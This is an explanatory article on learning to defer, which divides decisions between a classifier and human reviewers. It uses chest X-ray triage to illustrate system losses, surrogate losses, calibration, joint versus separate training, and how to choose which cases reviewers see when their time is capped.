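# Learning to defer to human experts when reviewers' time is limited

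## What does it mean for a model to learn when to defer?

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a model and a person. Training produces a model and a rule that decides whether the model or the person answers each case. Researchers judge the model and the rule together by the errors of the whole system, so a model that is mediocre overall can still do well on the cases it answers. The name dates from 2017, though the idea of a machine that declines to answer goes back to the 1950s.

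Chest X-rays, which account for around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, are a good example of this arrangement. The UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a remedy in which software reads every film, reports the normal ones itself, and passes the rest to a radiologist. British law does not yet allow this, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the report. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies and found that software could sort a weighted average of 42.3% of films without a radiologist, with individual studies ranging from 15.0% to 99.8%. In the one large study that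 ran on a live stream of patients, in Russia, the share was 54.8% of 575,549 films.

### The parts and the system loss

The classifier is the model that gives an answer, here "normal" or "abnormal". The deferral rule, which many papers call the rejector, takes the same film as input and sends it either to the classifier or to a person, called the reviewer. Papers usually call the reviewer an "expert", but the term does not imply that the person is always right. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides alone, and the deferral rate is the share sent to the reviewer. The Russian stream had a coverage of 54.8% and a deferral rate of 45.2%.

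In the basic version, either the classifier or a radiologist decides each case alone, and the deferral rule must choose between them before any radiologist has seen the image.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the errors of the whole system as one quantity. Let x be a case, y its true answer, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the reviewer's. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 when the classifier keeps the case and 1 when the reviewer gets it. The system loss is then

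L(h, r) = E( (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} )

where E stands for the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 when it is false. For any one case only one of the two terms counts. Suppose the classifier keeps 600 films out of 1,000 and gets 12 of them wrong, while the radiologist gets 20 of the other 400 wrong. The system loss is 32 in 1,000, or 3.2%.

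Published accuracy figures often cover only the first term of the loss, the model's errors on the cases it keeps. According to a reconstruction by Vasilev and colleagues, the Russian software passed 290 abnormal films as normal among the 315,491 it kept, or about one in 1,090. The full loss also depends on how well the radiologists read the remaining 260,058.

The simplest loss is the number of errors. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows any penalty in place of this count, so a missed cancer can weigh more than a false alarm, and each deferral can include a penalty for the reviewer's time. Neither version is easy to minimise directly, so training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

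### Chow's reject option

In a study of machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) let the machine reject a character instead of naming it, and assigned a weight to each error, rejection and correct reading. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection c. If the classifier is right with probability p, its average loss is 1 − p when it answers and c when it rejects, so it should answer only when p is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers when p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, and rejects when p is below 0.8.

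Chow's proof that no other rule gives a better trade-off assumes exact probabilities, but a working system has only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can work better than Chow's single threshold. They tested this by classifying 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell, England, into five kinds of field, and reported higher accuracy with separate thresholds at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to report the result, which favours whichever rule has more thresholds to adjust.

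In practice, a rejected case often goes to a person, but Chow's rule doesn't account for who that person is. The cost c is the same for every case, whoever receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) raised this objection in *Predict Responsibly* and proposed learning to defer as a fix. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but performs badly on the kind without pigment. Chow's rule hands those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, this adds errors, and the model should answer despite its low confidence. On illnesses the doctor knows well, however, the model should hand over even cases it is fairly confident about. Their other example is a judge who is inaccurate or biased about some group of defendants, where deferring less often on that group would be both fairer and more accurate.

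They also proved that the old rule is a special case of the new one. If the system loss includes a fixed penalty γ for each deferral, and the reviewer's expected loss is the same amount α on every case, then each deferral adds a constant α + γ to the loss. This matches Chow's set-up, which has a constant penalty for each rejection. His rule is therefore the right one for a reviewer who is equally reliable on every case, including one who never errs. For any other reviewer, it leaves out how their reliability varies between cases, which affects when the model should defer.

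### The best rule when reviews are unlimited

Mozannar and Sontag proved that if reviewers can take every case the rule sends them, system loss is smallest when the rule defers every case that the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to get right. In symbols, r(x) = 1 when P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x), where the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer given what the classifier can see. The expected loss on a case is one minus the classifier's probability of being right if the classifier keeps it, and one minus the reviewer's if it is deferred. Without a limit on reviews, the choice on one case doesn't affect any other, so the proof can treat each case separately. The gain from review is the reviewer's probability of being right minus the classifier's.

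If the classifier has a 60% chance of reading a film correctly and the radiologist has a 90% chance, the film should go to the radiologist, because deferring raises the chance of a correct reading by 30 percentage points. On a second film, the classifier has a 55% chance and the radiologist 50%. The classifier should keep this film, even though it is less likely to be right than on the first, because deferring would lower the chance of a correct reading by 5 points.

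No version of Chow's rule can get both films right. Any threshold high enough to hand over the first film, at 60%, also hands over the second, at 55%. With 100 films of each kind, the expected errors are these:

| Policy | Errors on the 60/90 films | Errors on the 55/50 films | Total in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier keeps everything | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Threshold between 55% and 60% | 40 | 50 | 90 |
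| Threshold above 60% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Compare classifier with reviewer | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The second row is the odd one. A threshold that defers only the least certain films does worse than having no reviewer at all.

A radiologist could reach 90% where the best possible classifier reaches 60% because the classifier is the best possible only for the information it receives, and the radiologist may have more. Madras and colleagues, like Mozannar and Sontag, allow the reviewer extra information, such as further tests or records that privacy rules keep out of the model. The deferral rule has to predict when that information will help without seeing it.

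### Calibration

The comparison needs two probabilities, but a real system has only estimates of them. An estimate is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, apply this to the reviewer's chance of being right. If the system puts that chance at 70%, the reviewer should be right in about 70 out of 100 such cases. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. In a simulated image-sorting task, they measured an error of 7.58% for Mozannar and Sontag's training method, after capping estimates above 100%, and 3.01% for their own.

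Gaps of that size matter near the boundary. If the system overrates the radiologist by five points on the 55/50 film, the two scores tie and the film can wrongly go to the radiologist. The same mistake on the 60/90 film would not change the decision.

Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. If a radiologist is right on 80% of films overall, a system that estimates the radiologist's accuracy as 80% on every film is perfectly calibrated. But it defers exactly when the classifier's own probability is 80% or less, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2. The gain from modelling the reviewer comes from calibrated estimates that vary from case to case.

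The classifier's probabilities may also be unreliable for cases unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these new cases from ambiguous ones. Most standard classifiers learn only the boundary between classes and don't measure how unusual a case is, so probabilities calibrated on last year's films may be badly off for films from a new scanner.

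### The accuracy–coverage curve

A system can run at many levels of coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides itself, so a single accuracy figure describes it poorly. The accuracy–coverage curve plots the combined accuracy of the classifier and reviewer against coverage. This is the classifier's accuracy alone at 100% coverage and the reviewer's alone at 0%. With a good deferral rule, combined accuracy at intermediate coverage is higher than either.

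The 200 films give a simple curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of films the classifier handles. The classifier alone (100% coverage) is right on 57.5% of them, and the radiologist alone (0% coverage) on 70%. At 50% coverage, the two together are right on 72.5% if the radiologist takes the films on which the classifier is 60% accurate and the radiologist 90%. If the radiologist instead takes the films the classifier is least certain about, as under Chow's rule, they are right on 55%.

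Older work on rejection uses a similar-looking plot, the accuracy–reject curve, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe as the standard one. It counts only the cases that the classifier kept, and on the same films it ranks the two rules the wrong way round. The classifier is 60% accurate on the films that Chow's rule keeps and 55% accurate on those that the better rule keeps. Someone reading only that curve would choose the rule that makes 90 errors over the one that makes 55. The older plot is a valid measure of the classifier, but it leaves out the reviewer's mistakes.

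The area under the accuracy–coverage curve summarizes the curve in a single number, which makes methods easy to rank. For the 200 films, the area is about 0.68 for the better rule and 0.59 for Chow's. But the area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, and a hospital whose radiologists can read a tenth of the films needs only the accuracy at 90% coverage. Drawing the curve can also take a lot of computation, because when the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, each new level of coverage may require training both again.

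### Three assumptions that fail in practice

The best rule above assumes unlimited reviews. It sends a film to the radiologist for any gain, or even a tie, no matter how many films are already waiting. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), who work on fraud alerts at a bank-security company, point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one analyst outperforms the model and all the other analysts, the best rule sends every alert to that analyst. A service with 330,000 late X-rays has to choose among the films that would benefit from review, so a positive gain is no longer enough reason to defer.

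Learning to defer also assumes that the system can estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right on each case. Mozannar and Sontag's method requires a sample of the reviewer's past decisions along with the true answers. Alves and colleagues note that with several reviewers, the established methods need every reviewer's answer on every training case, while most workplaces have one answer per case. Even less evidence is available once the system is running. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that receive human answers late and only for the cases they deferred. Radiologists don't see the films that a classifier handles itself, so Nash and colleagues suggest that they read a random sample of those films as an audit.

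*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) observes that most existing systems treat a reviewer's accuracy as fixed, although people tire and their performance shifts over a working day. Deferral may cause some of this change. Nash and colleagues worry that once software removes the normal films, radiologists will face a list of harder ones, tire sooner, and lose some of their feel for what a normal film looks like. They suggest, among other remedies, leaving some normal films on the list, but this would take up reading time that the software was meant to save.

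## How are the model and the deferral rule trained?

The system loss counts mistakes, which makes it hard to train on directly. Training a neural network involves calculating how the loss changes as each parameter moves slightly, then moving the parameters in the direction that lowers it. These slight moves usually change no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction to move the parameters. The classifier and the deferral rule also depend on each other. Whether to defer a film depends on how well the classifier reads it, and the classifier only needs to read well the films that the rule keeps.

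*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with deferral can be hard even for linear models, which separate cases with a single flat boundary. Without deferral, if some linear classifier sorts every training case correctly, a standard method finds one quickly. With deferral, even if a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule exist that together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair noticeably better than coin-tossing. This result assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, differ, as most computer scientists believe. The proof uses a reviewer who always answers "no", so the system answers "yes" only when the classifier answers "yes" and the rule does not defer the case. Finding a good pair then means learning the overlap of two linear regions, which researchers already knew to be hard.

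### The softmax surrogate

Training therefore lowers a surrogate loss instead of the count. Most later work builds on the surrogate loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020, which treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Their classifier produces K + 1 scores, one for each of the K classes and one for "defer". If "defer" scores highest, the case goes to the reviewer. Otherwise, the classifier answers with the highest-scoring class.

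The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of option k is p_k = exp(g_k) / Σ exp(g_j), where g_k is its score and the sum runs over all K + 1 options. With y the true answer and m the reviewer's, the loss on one training case is

−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the share assigned to the true answer rises. The second term counts only if the reviewer was right, and it falls as the share assigned to deferring rises.

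Take an abnormal film with invented scores of 1 for "normal", 0 for "abnormal" and 0.5 for "defer". The shares are 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307, so the classifier keeps the film and wrongly calls it normal. If the radiologist read this film correctly, the loss is 1.68 + 1.18 = 2.86, and if not, it is 1.68. What matters for training is the direction in which the loss pushes each score. Here are the scores after one adjustment, with a step far larger than a real one so that the effect is visible:

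| | Before | After, if the radiologist was right | After, if the radiologist was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" score | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| "Abnormal" score | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| "Defer" score | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Decision | Keep, "normal" | Defer | Keep, "abnormal" |

Either way the film now gets a correct reading. In the middle column the scores for "abnormal" and "defer" both rise, because the loss still trains the classifier toward the right answer when the radiologist reads the film correctly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add an optional weight α to the first term on cases the reviewer gets right. Setting α below 1 reduces the emphasis on fitting those cases.

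### Consistency

Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the defer share settles at a / (1 + a), where a is the reviewer's probability of being right on the case, and the share of each class settles at its true probability divided by 1 + a. The defer share is then the largest when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the classifier, and deferring in those cases is the best rule when reviews are unlimited. On the film where the classifier has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist 90%, the shares are 0.32 for the likelier class and 0.47 for "defer", so the film goes to the radiologist. On the film where the chances are 55% and 50%, the shares are 0.37 and 0.33, so the classifier's prediction is used.

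This property is called consistency. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines it to mean that whenever the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the system loss also approaches its lowest possible value. A consistency bound also limits how far the system loss can be from its lowest value, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the bound for the logarithmic loss contains a square root, so halving the guaranteed gap for the system loss requires cutting the gap for the surrogate loss to a quarter.

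The earlier loss of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel lacks this property. It averages the classifier's training loss and the reviewer's errors, weighted by how likely each is to make the decision. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images shrank towards zero while the reviewer's did not change, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

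### Probabilities above 100%

The same formulas give an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy from a trained system's defer share, a = p_defer / (1 − p_defer). The defer share should be at most one half, which corresponds to a perfect reviewer, but the softmax function doesn't enforce this limit. A share of 0.6, for example, gives an estimated accuracy of 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick found that this happens often. With a simulated reviewer who was right 75% of the time on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the rest, the estimate exceeded 100% on 3,940 of 10,000 test images. The deferral decision can still be sound, since any case with a defer share above one half goes to the reviewer. The exact estimates matter more when a service can review only some of its deferred films and wants to rank them by how much a radiologist would add.

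Verma and Nalisnick fix this with the one-vs-all loss, which treats each output as the answer to a separate yes/no question, such as "is this film abnormal?" or "will the reviewer be right?". The function 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) converts each score into a number between 0 and 1, so a defer score of 0.5 gives an estimated 62% chance that the reviewer is right. This loss is also consistent. On 10,015 images of skin lesions, where a second neural network with access to patient details played the reviewer, the distance between predicted and actual reviewer error was 8.0, against 26.7 for the softmax loss. Accuracy was about as good or better in their tests. However, the class probabilities no longer add up to 1, so only the top one is usable, and Verma and Nalisnick expect the method to perform poorly when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

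### When each review has a price

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that adding a fixed penalty c for every deferral damages the classifier. When c is above zero, the softmax loss gains a term that rewards probability placed on every class, including the wrong ones. On a case that the reviewer gets wrong, the ideal softmax probability for class k becomes (P(y = k | x) + c) / (1 + Kc), where K is the number of classes.

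Suppose there are 100 classes, c is 0.5 and the true answer is certain. The true class should then get a share of 2.9% and each wrong class 1.0%. Without the cost, the shares would be 100% and 0%. The true class still has the largest share, so the loss remains consistent, but a two-point margin is easy to get wrong with a limited training set. With two classes, the ideal shares are 75% and 25%, so the problem is much smaller. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the classifier's accuracy on its own training images fell as c rose, which is underfitting. The same happened with the one-vs-all loss once Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to include a cost.

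Both of their repairs keep the cost from affecting the classifier. In threshold correction, training runs with c = 0, and the system then defers when the classifier's estimated error is at least the reviewer's estimated error plus c. The 60/90 film has errors of 40% and 10%, so it goes to the radiologist as long as c is no more than 0.30. The cost can change from hour to hour without retraining, which suits a service whose reviewers are busier at some times than others. The other repair freezes the classifier and then trains only the defer score, with the cost included.

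The problem returns with several reviewers, even without a fixed cost. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) traces it to the loss term that sums all the reviewers' contributions.

### Models of limited flexibility

Consistency is a guarantee for models that can represent any function. A hospital with a few thousand films read by its own radiologists may train a much simpler model, such as a linear model on top of an existing network. Mozannar and colleagues tested the losses on artificial data where a linear model and a linear deferral rule can together achieve perfect accuracy. The softmax loss reached 89.1% accuracy and the one-vs-all loss 91.8%.

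The trouble comes from the first term of the softmax loss. Imagine a film that the radiologist reads correctly, with a defer share of 0.99 and a share of 0.005 for the true answer. The decision could not be better, yet the loss is 5.31, almost all of it for the classifier's failure on a film it will never decide. A simple model then spends its limited capacity on such films. Mozannar and colleagues proposed this loss instead:

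−2 log( p_y + 1{m = y} · p_defer )

On the same film this loss is 0.01, because when the reviewer is right, a high share for either the true answer or "defer" is enough to make the loss small. If the chosen type of model contains a model and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising this loss finds such a pair, a property known as realizable consistency. Training with this loss reached 97.9% on the artificial data. However, the loss has more than one local minimum, so training could in principle stop at the wrong one, and the team could not prove that the loss is consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) gives losses with both kinds of consistency.

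On small datasets, a commercial solver can also search directly for the best linear classifier and deferral rule. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task of minimizing training errors as a mixed-integer linear program, with two yes/no variables per training case, one for whether the rule defers it and one for whether the classifier gets it wrong. A cap on deferrals can be added as a constraint. On 1,000 artificial cases, where the lowest achievable error was 7.5%, the exact method had an error of 11.2% on new cases, compared with 17.8% for their new loss and 21.4% for the softmax loss. The program becomes too slow on large datasets.

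The differences shrink on real data. For spotting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, the new loss (in a modified form) scored 97.6%. Training the classifier and a model of the reviewer separately, then comparing their confidence, scored 97.8%. For another finding, airspace opacity, the new loss scored 91.3% and the separately trained models 90.5%. On hate speech, a rule that ignored the reviewer and deferred whenever the classifier was unsure scored highest, at 92.6%. Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the simple comparison of confidences first.

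### Adding a rule to a finished model

The softmax loss is still a common starting point. Mou and colleagues used it in 2026 for reviewers whose accuracy changes over time, by making the defer score depend on the reviewer's recent record. Theoretical work has moved towards several reviewers and limited classes of models. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves bounds that apply to a specific class of models, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives to the extra "defer" outputs. Post-hoc learning to defer starts from an already trained classifier, because retraining a large model can cost too much.

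With one reviewer and a plain error count, the post-hoc problem is fairly simple. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that cases where the classifier and reviewer are both right or both wrong don't affect the rule, because the system loss is the same whoever decides. If exactly one of them is right on 160 films out of 1,000, the task is to predict whether the classifier or the reviewer will be right on films like those 160. The other 840 films contribute nothing, which is a drawback because reviewers' answers are expensive to collect.

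*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) trains a small model on every case to predict a target from the classifier's outputs. The target is 1 if only the second decision-maker is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise. If the classifier's outputs contain little information about when the second decision-maker will be right, the learned rule ends up deferring when the classifier is unsure.

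In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) weight each training case by exp(−loss / γ), with γ set to 0.5, once using the classifier's losses and once using the radiologist's. If the loss is a plain error count, a correct answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong one 0.14. On the 60/90 film, where the classifier has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist 90%, the average weights are 0.65 and 0.91, a ratio of 0.72. On the 55/50 film the ratio is 1.08. A rule that defers when the ratio is 1 or less correctly sends the first film to the radiologist and leaves the second to the classifier. To estimate the ratio for a new film without asking the radiologist, they train a yes/no classifier to tell the two weighted copies of the data apart. Moving the cut-off changes the deferral rate without retraining.

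In Soen and colleagues' experiments, the "expert" was usually a larger neural network, so the results are better evidence about the method than about people. All the methods did about equally well on clean images. When the team added wrong labels, made some classes rare or gave the expert a speciality, the density-ratio loss usually ranked first or second, and deferring on low confidence did very badly in one of the specialist tests. Directly predicting the difference between expert and classifier, as in the 2023 work, did best in two settings and very badly in a third. Soen and colleagues proved exact consistency only for the plain error count and one fixed deferral cost at a time.

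### Joint or separate training

Post-hoc methods train the classifier first and the deferral rule second. Methods that use the softmax loss or the one-vs-all loss train both together. The argument for joint training is that a classifier with limited capacity shouldn't use that capacity on cases that a person will handle.

Mozannar and Sontag compared joint and separate training on artificial data with two groups of cases. In one group, the reviewer was as accurate as anyone could be. Over 200 random versions of the data, with linear models, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). The gain appeared only when they set α to 0, so that the classifier learned nothing from cases the reviewer got right. With α at 0.5 or 1, joint training matched separate training.

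How much joint training can improve on separate training depends on how flexible the classifier is. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measured flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a type of model can label in every possible way. If the classifier's dimension is d, separate training does worse by at least 1 / (d + 1) in some situations. A linear classifier with ten inputs has d = 11, so the gap can be at least 8 percentage points. For suitably chosen types of model, the gap is at most the deferral rule's dimension divided by the classifier's, which is one percentage point if the rule's dimension is 100 and the classifier's is 10,000.

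Charusaie and colleagues also point out that separate training can use more data. A hospital may have many thousands of films with a confirmed diagnosis but only a few hundred read by the radiologist who will read the deferred ones. Separate training can fit the classifier on all the films, while plain joint training can use only the few hundred. However, joint training needs only one network, while the simple comparison needs two, and this can help when data are scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, all labelled by a simulated reviewer, Mozannar and Sontag got 70.1% from joint training and 62.3% from separate training.

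In another of their tests, human answers existed for only a small part of the images, and they filled in the rest by predicting when the person would be wrong. Joint training again scored higher, 96.3% to 95.1%, but it sent 48% of the images to people, compared with 21% for separate training. Where reviewers are scarce, a gain of 1.2 points doesn't justify more than twice the human work. The test also doesn't show which method would do better if both sent the same share of images to people.

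Alves and colleagues object that joint training makes the classifier weakest on the cases it would normally defer. This matters more when reviewers' availability varies, because the classifier has to decide those cases itself when reviewers are off shift.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 films, 600 are routine and 400 were taken at the bedside, which makes them harder to read. Radiologists are right on 90% of the bedside films. A separately trained classifier is right on 88% of the routine films and 80% of the bedside films, while a jointly trained classifier is right on 95% of the routine films and 60% of the bedside films. Both systems classify the routine films and defer the bedside films to the radiologists, who may not have time to read them all.

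| Bedside films the radiologists read | Errors, separate training | Errors, joint training |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 112 | 70 |
| 200 | 132 | 130 |
| None | 152 | 190 |

Joint training makes fewer errors as long as the radiologists read more than 190 of the 400 films, so it keeps its advantage on average even if they are occasionally absent. But on a night without any radiologist, the jointly trained classifier makes 160 errors on the bedside films, twice as many as the other classifier. Those errors may also do the most harm, because bedside films are taken of patients too ill to go to the X-ray room.

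Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have a high error on the cases it defers. To address this, they mix in an ordinary classification loss on all cases, with a weight that sets how far the classifier specialises. At one extreme, the system behaves like one that defers on low confidence, and at the other it adapts fully to the reviewer. With the mixed loss, training is no longer guaranteed to find a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule. A hospital could also keep a separately trained classifier in reserve for when no reviewer is available, but it would then have to maintain two models.

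The objection also weakens as classifiers get more flexible. At the optimum of the softmax loss with α = 1, the classifier gives the most probable answer on every case, including those it defers, so it loses no accuracy on the deferred cases. The benefit of joint training and the danger Alves and colleagues describe both come from limited capacity, so both should be smaller in a large network.

There is little direct evidence of how a jointly trained classifier performs when reviewers are unavailable. A test would train a classifier jointly, remove the reviewers and count its errors on the cases it had deferred. Alves and colleagues argue from how joint training works that this is a risk, and Mozannar and colleagues concede it, but neither group measures it. Alves and colleagues do cite a comparison with several reviewers in which a separately trained one-vs-all system beat a jointly trained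 softmax one. They attribute the result to the softmax loss's poor calibration, so it is little evidence about absent reviewers. Their own system trains the classifier on all cases and fits a second model to predict how often each reviewer is right, so a change in the rota affects only who gets which case. That is the safer choice for a large classifier and a rota that changes daily, while joint training has more to offer when the model is small and the reviewers are reliably available.

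## Which cases should go to people when only some can?

Most of the training methods above assume that reviewers can take every deferred case. If radiologists could improve on the classifier for 500 of a day's 1,000 films but have time to read only 200, the service needs a way to choose the 200. The simplest version of the problem has one reviewer, or a pool of reviewers who are equally good on any given film, and a review cap, which limits the number or share of films they can take.

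### Ranking cases by gain

Suppose five films arrive and the radiologist has time for two.

| Film | Classifier right | Radiologist right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| B | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| C | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| D | 58% | 50% | −8 points |
| E | 95% | 97% | +2 points |

The classifier alone gets 3.38 of the five right on average. Sending the two films it is least certain about, A and D, lowers the average to 3.35, because the radiologist is worse than the classifier on D and only slightly better on A. Sending the two the radiologist reads most accurately, C and E, raises it to 3.65, but uses a slot on a film the classifier would almost certainly get right. Sending B and C, where the radiologist improves most on the classifier, gives the highest average, 3.93.

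Here is what happens as the number of slots grows and the radiologist takes the films in order of gain:

| Films reviewed | Film added | Average number right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 3.38 |
| 1 | B | 3.68 |
| 2 | C | 3.93 |
| 3 | A | 3.98 |
| 4 | E | 4.00 |
| 5 | D | 3.92 |

Each extra slot adds less benefit than the one before. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) proved in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that this always holds when a service picks cases in order of expected saving, and that cases chosen under a small cap are still chosen when the cap grows. The fifth slot does harm, so a radiologist with time for all five films should still leave D to the classifier. A quota that forced the radiologist to read all five films would give slightly worse results than reading only B and C.

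Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried this kind of ranking on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A neural network had an error rate of about 4% and the doctors about 5.5%, but the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the network on 5% of the photographs. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the main network's, and ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions. The best split between doctors and network brought the error rate down to about 3.5%. Some of this improvement came from giving each photograph left to the doctors more readings, since the total number of readings stayed the same.

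Ranking by the main network's own uncertainty also helped, but less. Ranking by the true difference in error, which nobody knows in advance, did much better than ranking by the predicted difference, so better predictions could have improved the results considerably.

### The shadow price

A short derivation shows why ranking by gain is the best rule. Let g(x) be the gain from review on case x, let r(x) be 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if not, and let k be the cap. The task is to make Σ r(x) · g(x) as large as possible while keeping Σ r(x) at k or below. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a charge λ of zero or more on every slot used. Adding λ · (k − Σ r(x)) to the total gain gives

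Σ r(x) · (g(x) − λ) + λk

For any choice within the cap, the added part is never negative, so this expression is at least as large as the total gain. Each case contributes to it separately, so it is largest when r(x) is 1 for exactly the cases with a gain above λ. No choice within the cap can therefore gain more than Σ max(g(x) − λ, 0) + λk. If exactly k cases have a gain above λ, deferring those k reaches this limit, so no other choice gains more. If fewer than k cases have a positive gain, λ is 0 and the remaining review slots go unused.

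On the five films, any λ between 0.05 and 0.25 selects B and C. With λ = 0.10, the limit is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.55, which equals the total gain from B and C. One more slot would go to film A and add 0.05, so the shadow price is 0.05. With thousands of films, the gains lie close together and the range of cut-offs shrinks almost to a single value. A manager can use that value to decide whether to hire. If the shadow price is 0.05 and another hour of a radiologist's time covers ten films, the hour adds half a correct reading on average.

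Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved the same result for any loss and a cap b on the share of cases. The best cut-off is the τ ≥ 0 that minimises τb plus the average of max(gain − τ, 0). They also warn that when reviewers disagree, the gain should be calculated from the average of the reviewers' errors, because the error of their average is too low. If the true measurement is 5 and two radiologists say 4 and 6, their average is right, but whichever of them gets the case will be off by 1.

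The derivation assumes that exactly k cases have a gain above some λ. This assumption fails when large groups of cases share the same gain, for instance because the system scores films in coarse bands. Suppose the cap is 400 films out of 1,000. One group of 300 films has a gain of 30 points, another of 250 has 28 points, and a third of 150 has 24 points. A service that must treat all films in a group alike does best by sending the second and third groups, which adds 106 correct readings. Sending the first group and 100 films drawn at random from the second adds 118.

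*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves that finding the best choice without random draws is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. The proof builds on the knapsack problem of filling a bag of fixed size with the most valuable items. If the rule may draw at random, the problem becomes linear and the cut-off solves it.

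### Three ways to keep to a cap

A service can set a fixed penalty for each deferral, as Narasimhan and colleagues and Soen and colleagues do, and defer whenever the gain is at least that large. Alternatively, it can find the cut-off that would have sent the right share of past films to review and apply it to new films. Or it can collect a batch, such as one day's films, rank them and send the top ones to review.

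In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared the first two ideas for a classifier that can decline to answer, without modelling the person who takes over. They proved that a penalty for each rejection and a target for coverage lead to the same form of rule, which rejects a case when its expected loss is above a threshold. The threshold equals the penalty if there is one, but under a coverage target it depends on how the expected losses are spread across all the cases, so it has to change whenever the mix of cases does.

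Suppose a radiology service has 1,000 films a day and its radiologists can review at most 200. On an ordinary day, 60 films have a gain of 30 points, 140 have a gain of 15 points, and the rest have 3 points or less. A penalty of 10 points for each film sent to the radiologists results in exactly 200 being sent, and so does a 10-point threshold chosen from last month's films. During a flu outbreak, 200 films have a gain of 30 points and 250 have a gain of 15.

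| Method | Films sent on an ordinary day | Films sent on the first day of the outbreak | Films sent after a month of outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 10 points | 200 | 450 | 450 |
| Threshold from last month's films | 200 | 450 | 200 |
| Top 200 of the day | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The price and the threshold both send more than twice as many films as the radiologists can read. If the radiologists work through the 450 in order of arrival and stop at 200, they add about 43 correct readings, compared with 60 if they read the top 200. The shadow price has risen from at most 3 points to 15, and neither method adjusts for this on the first day. The price stays wrong until somebody changes it. The threshold catches up once last month's data include the outbreak, but then sends too few films when the outbreak ends.

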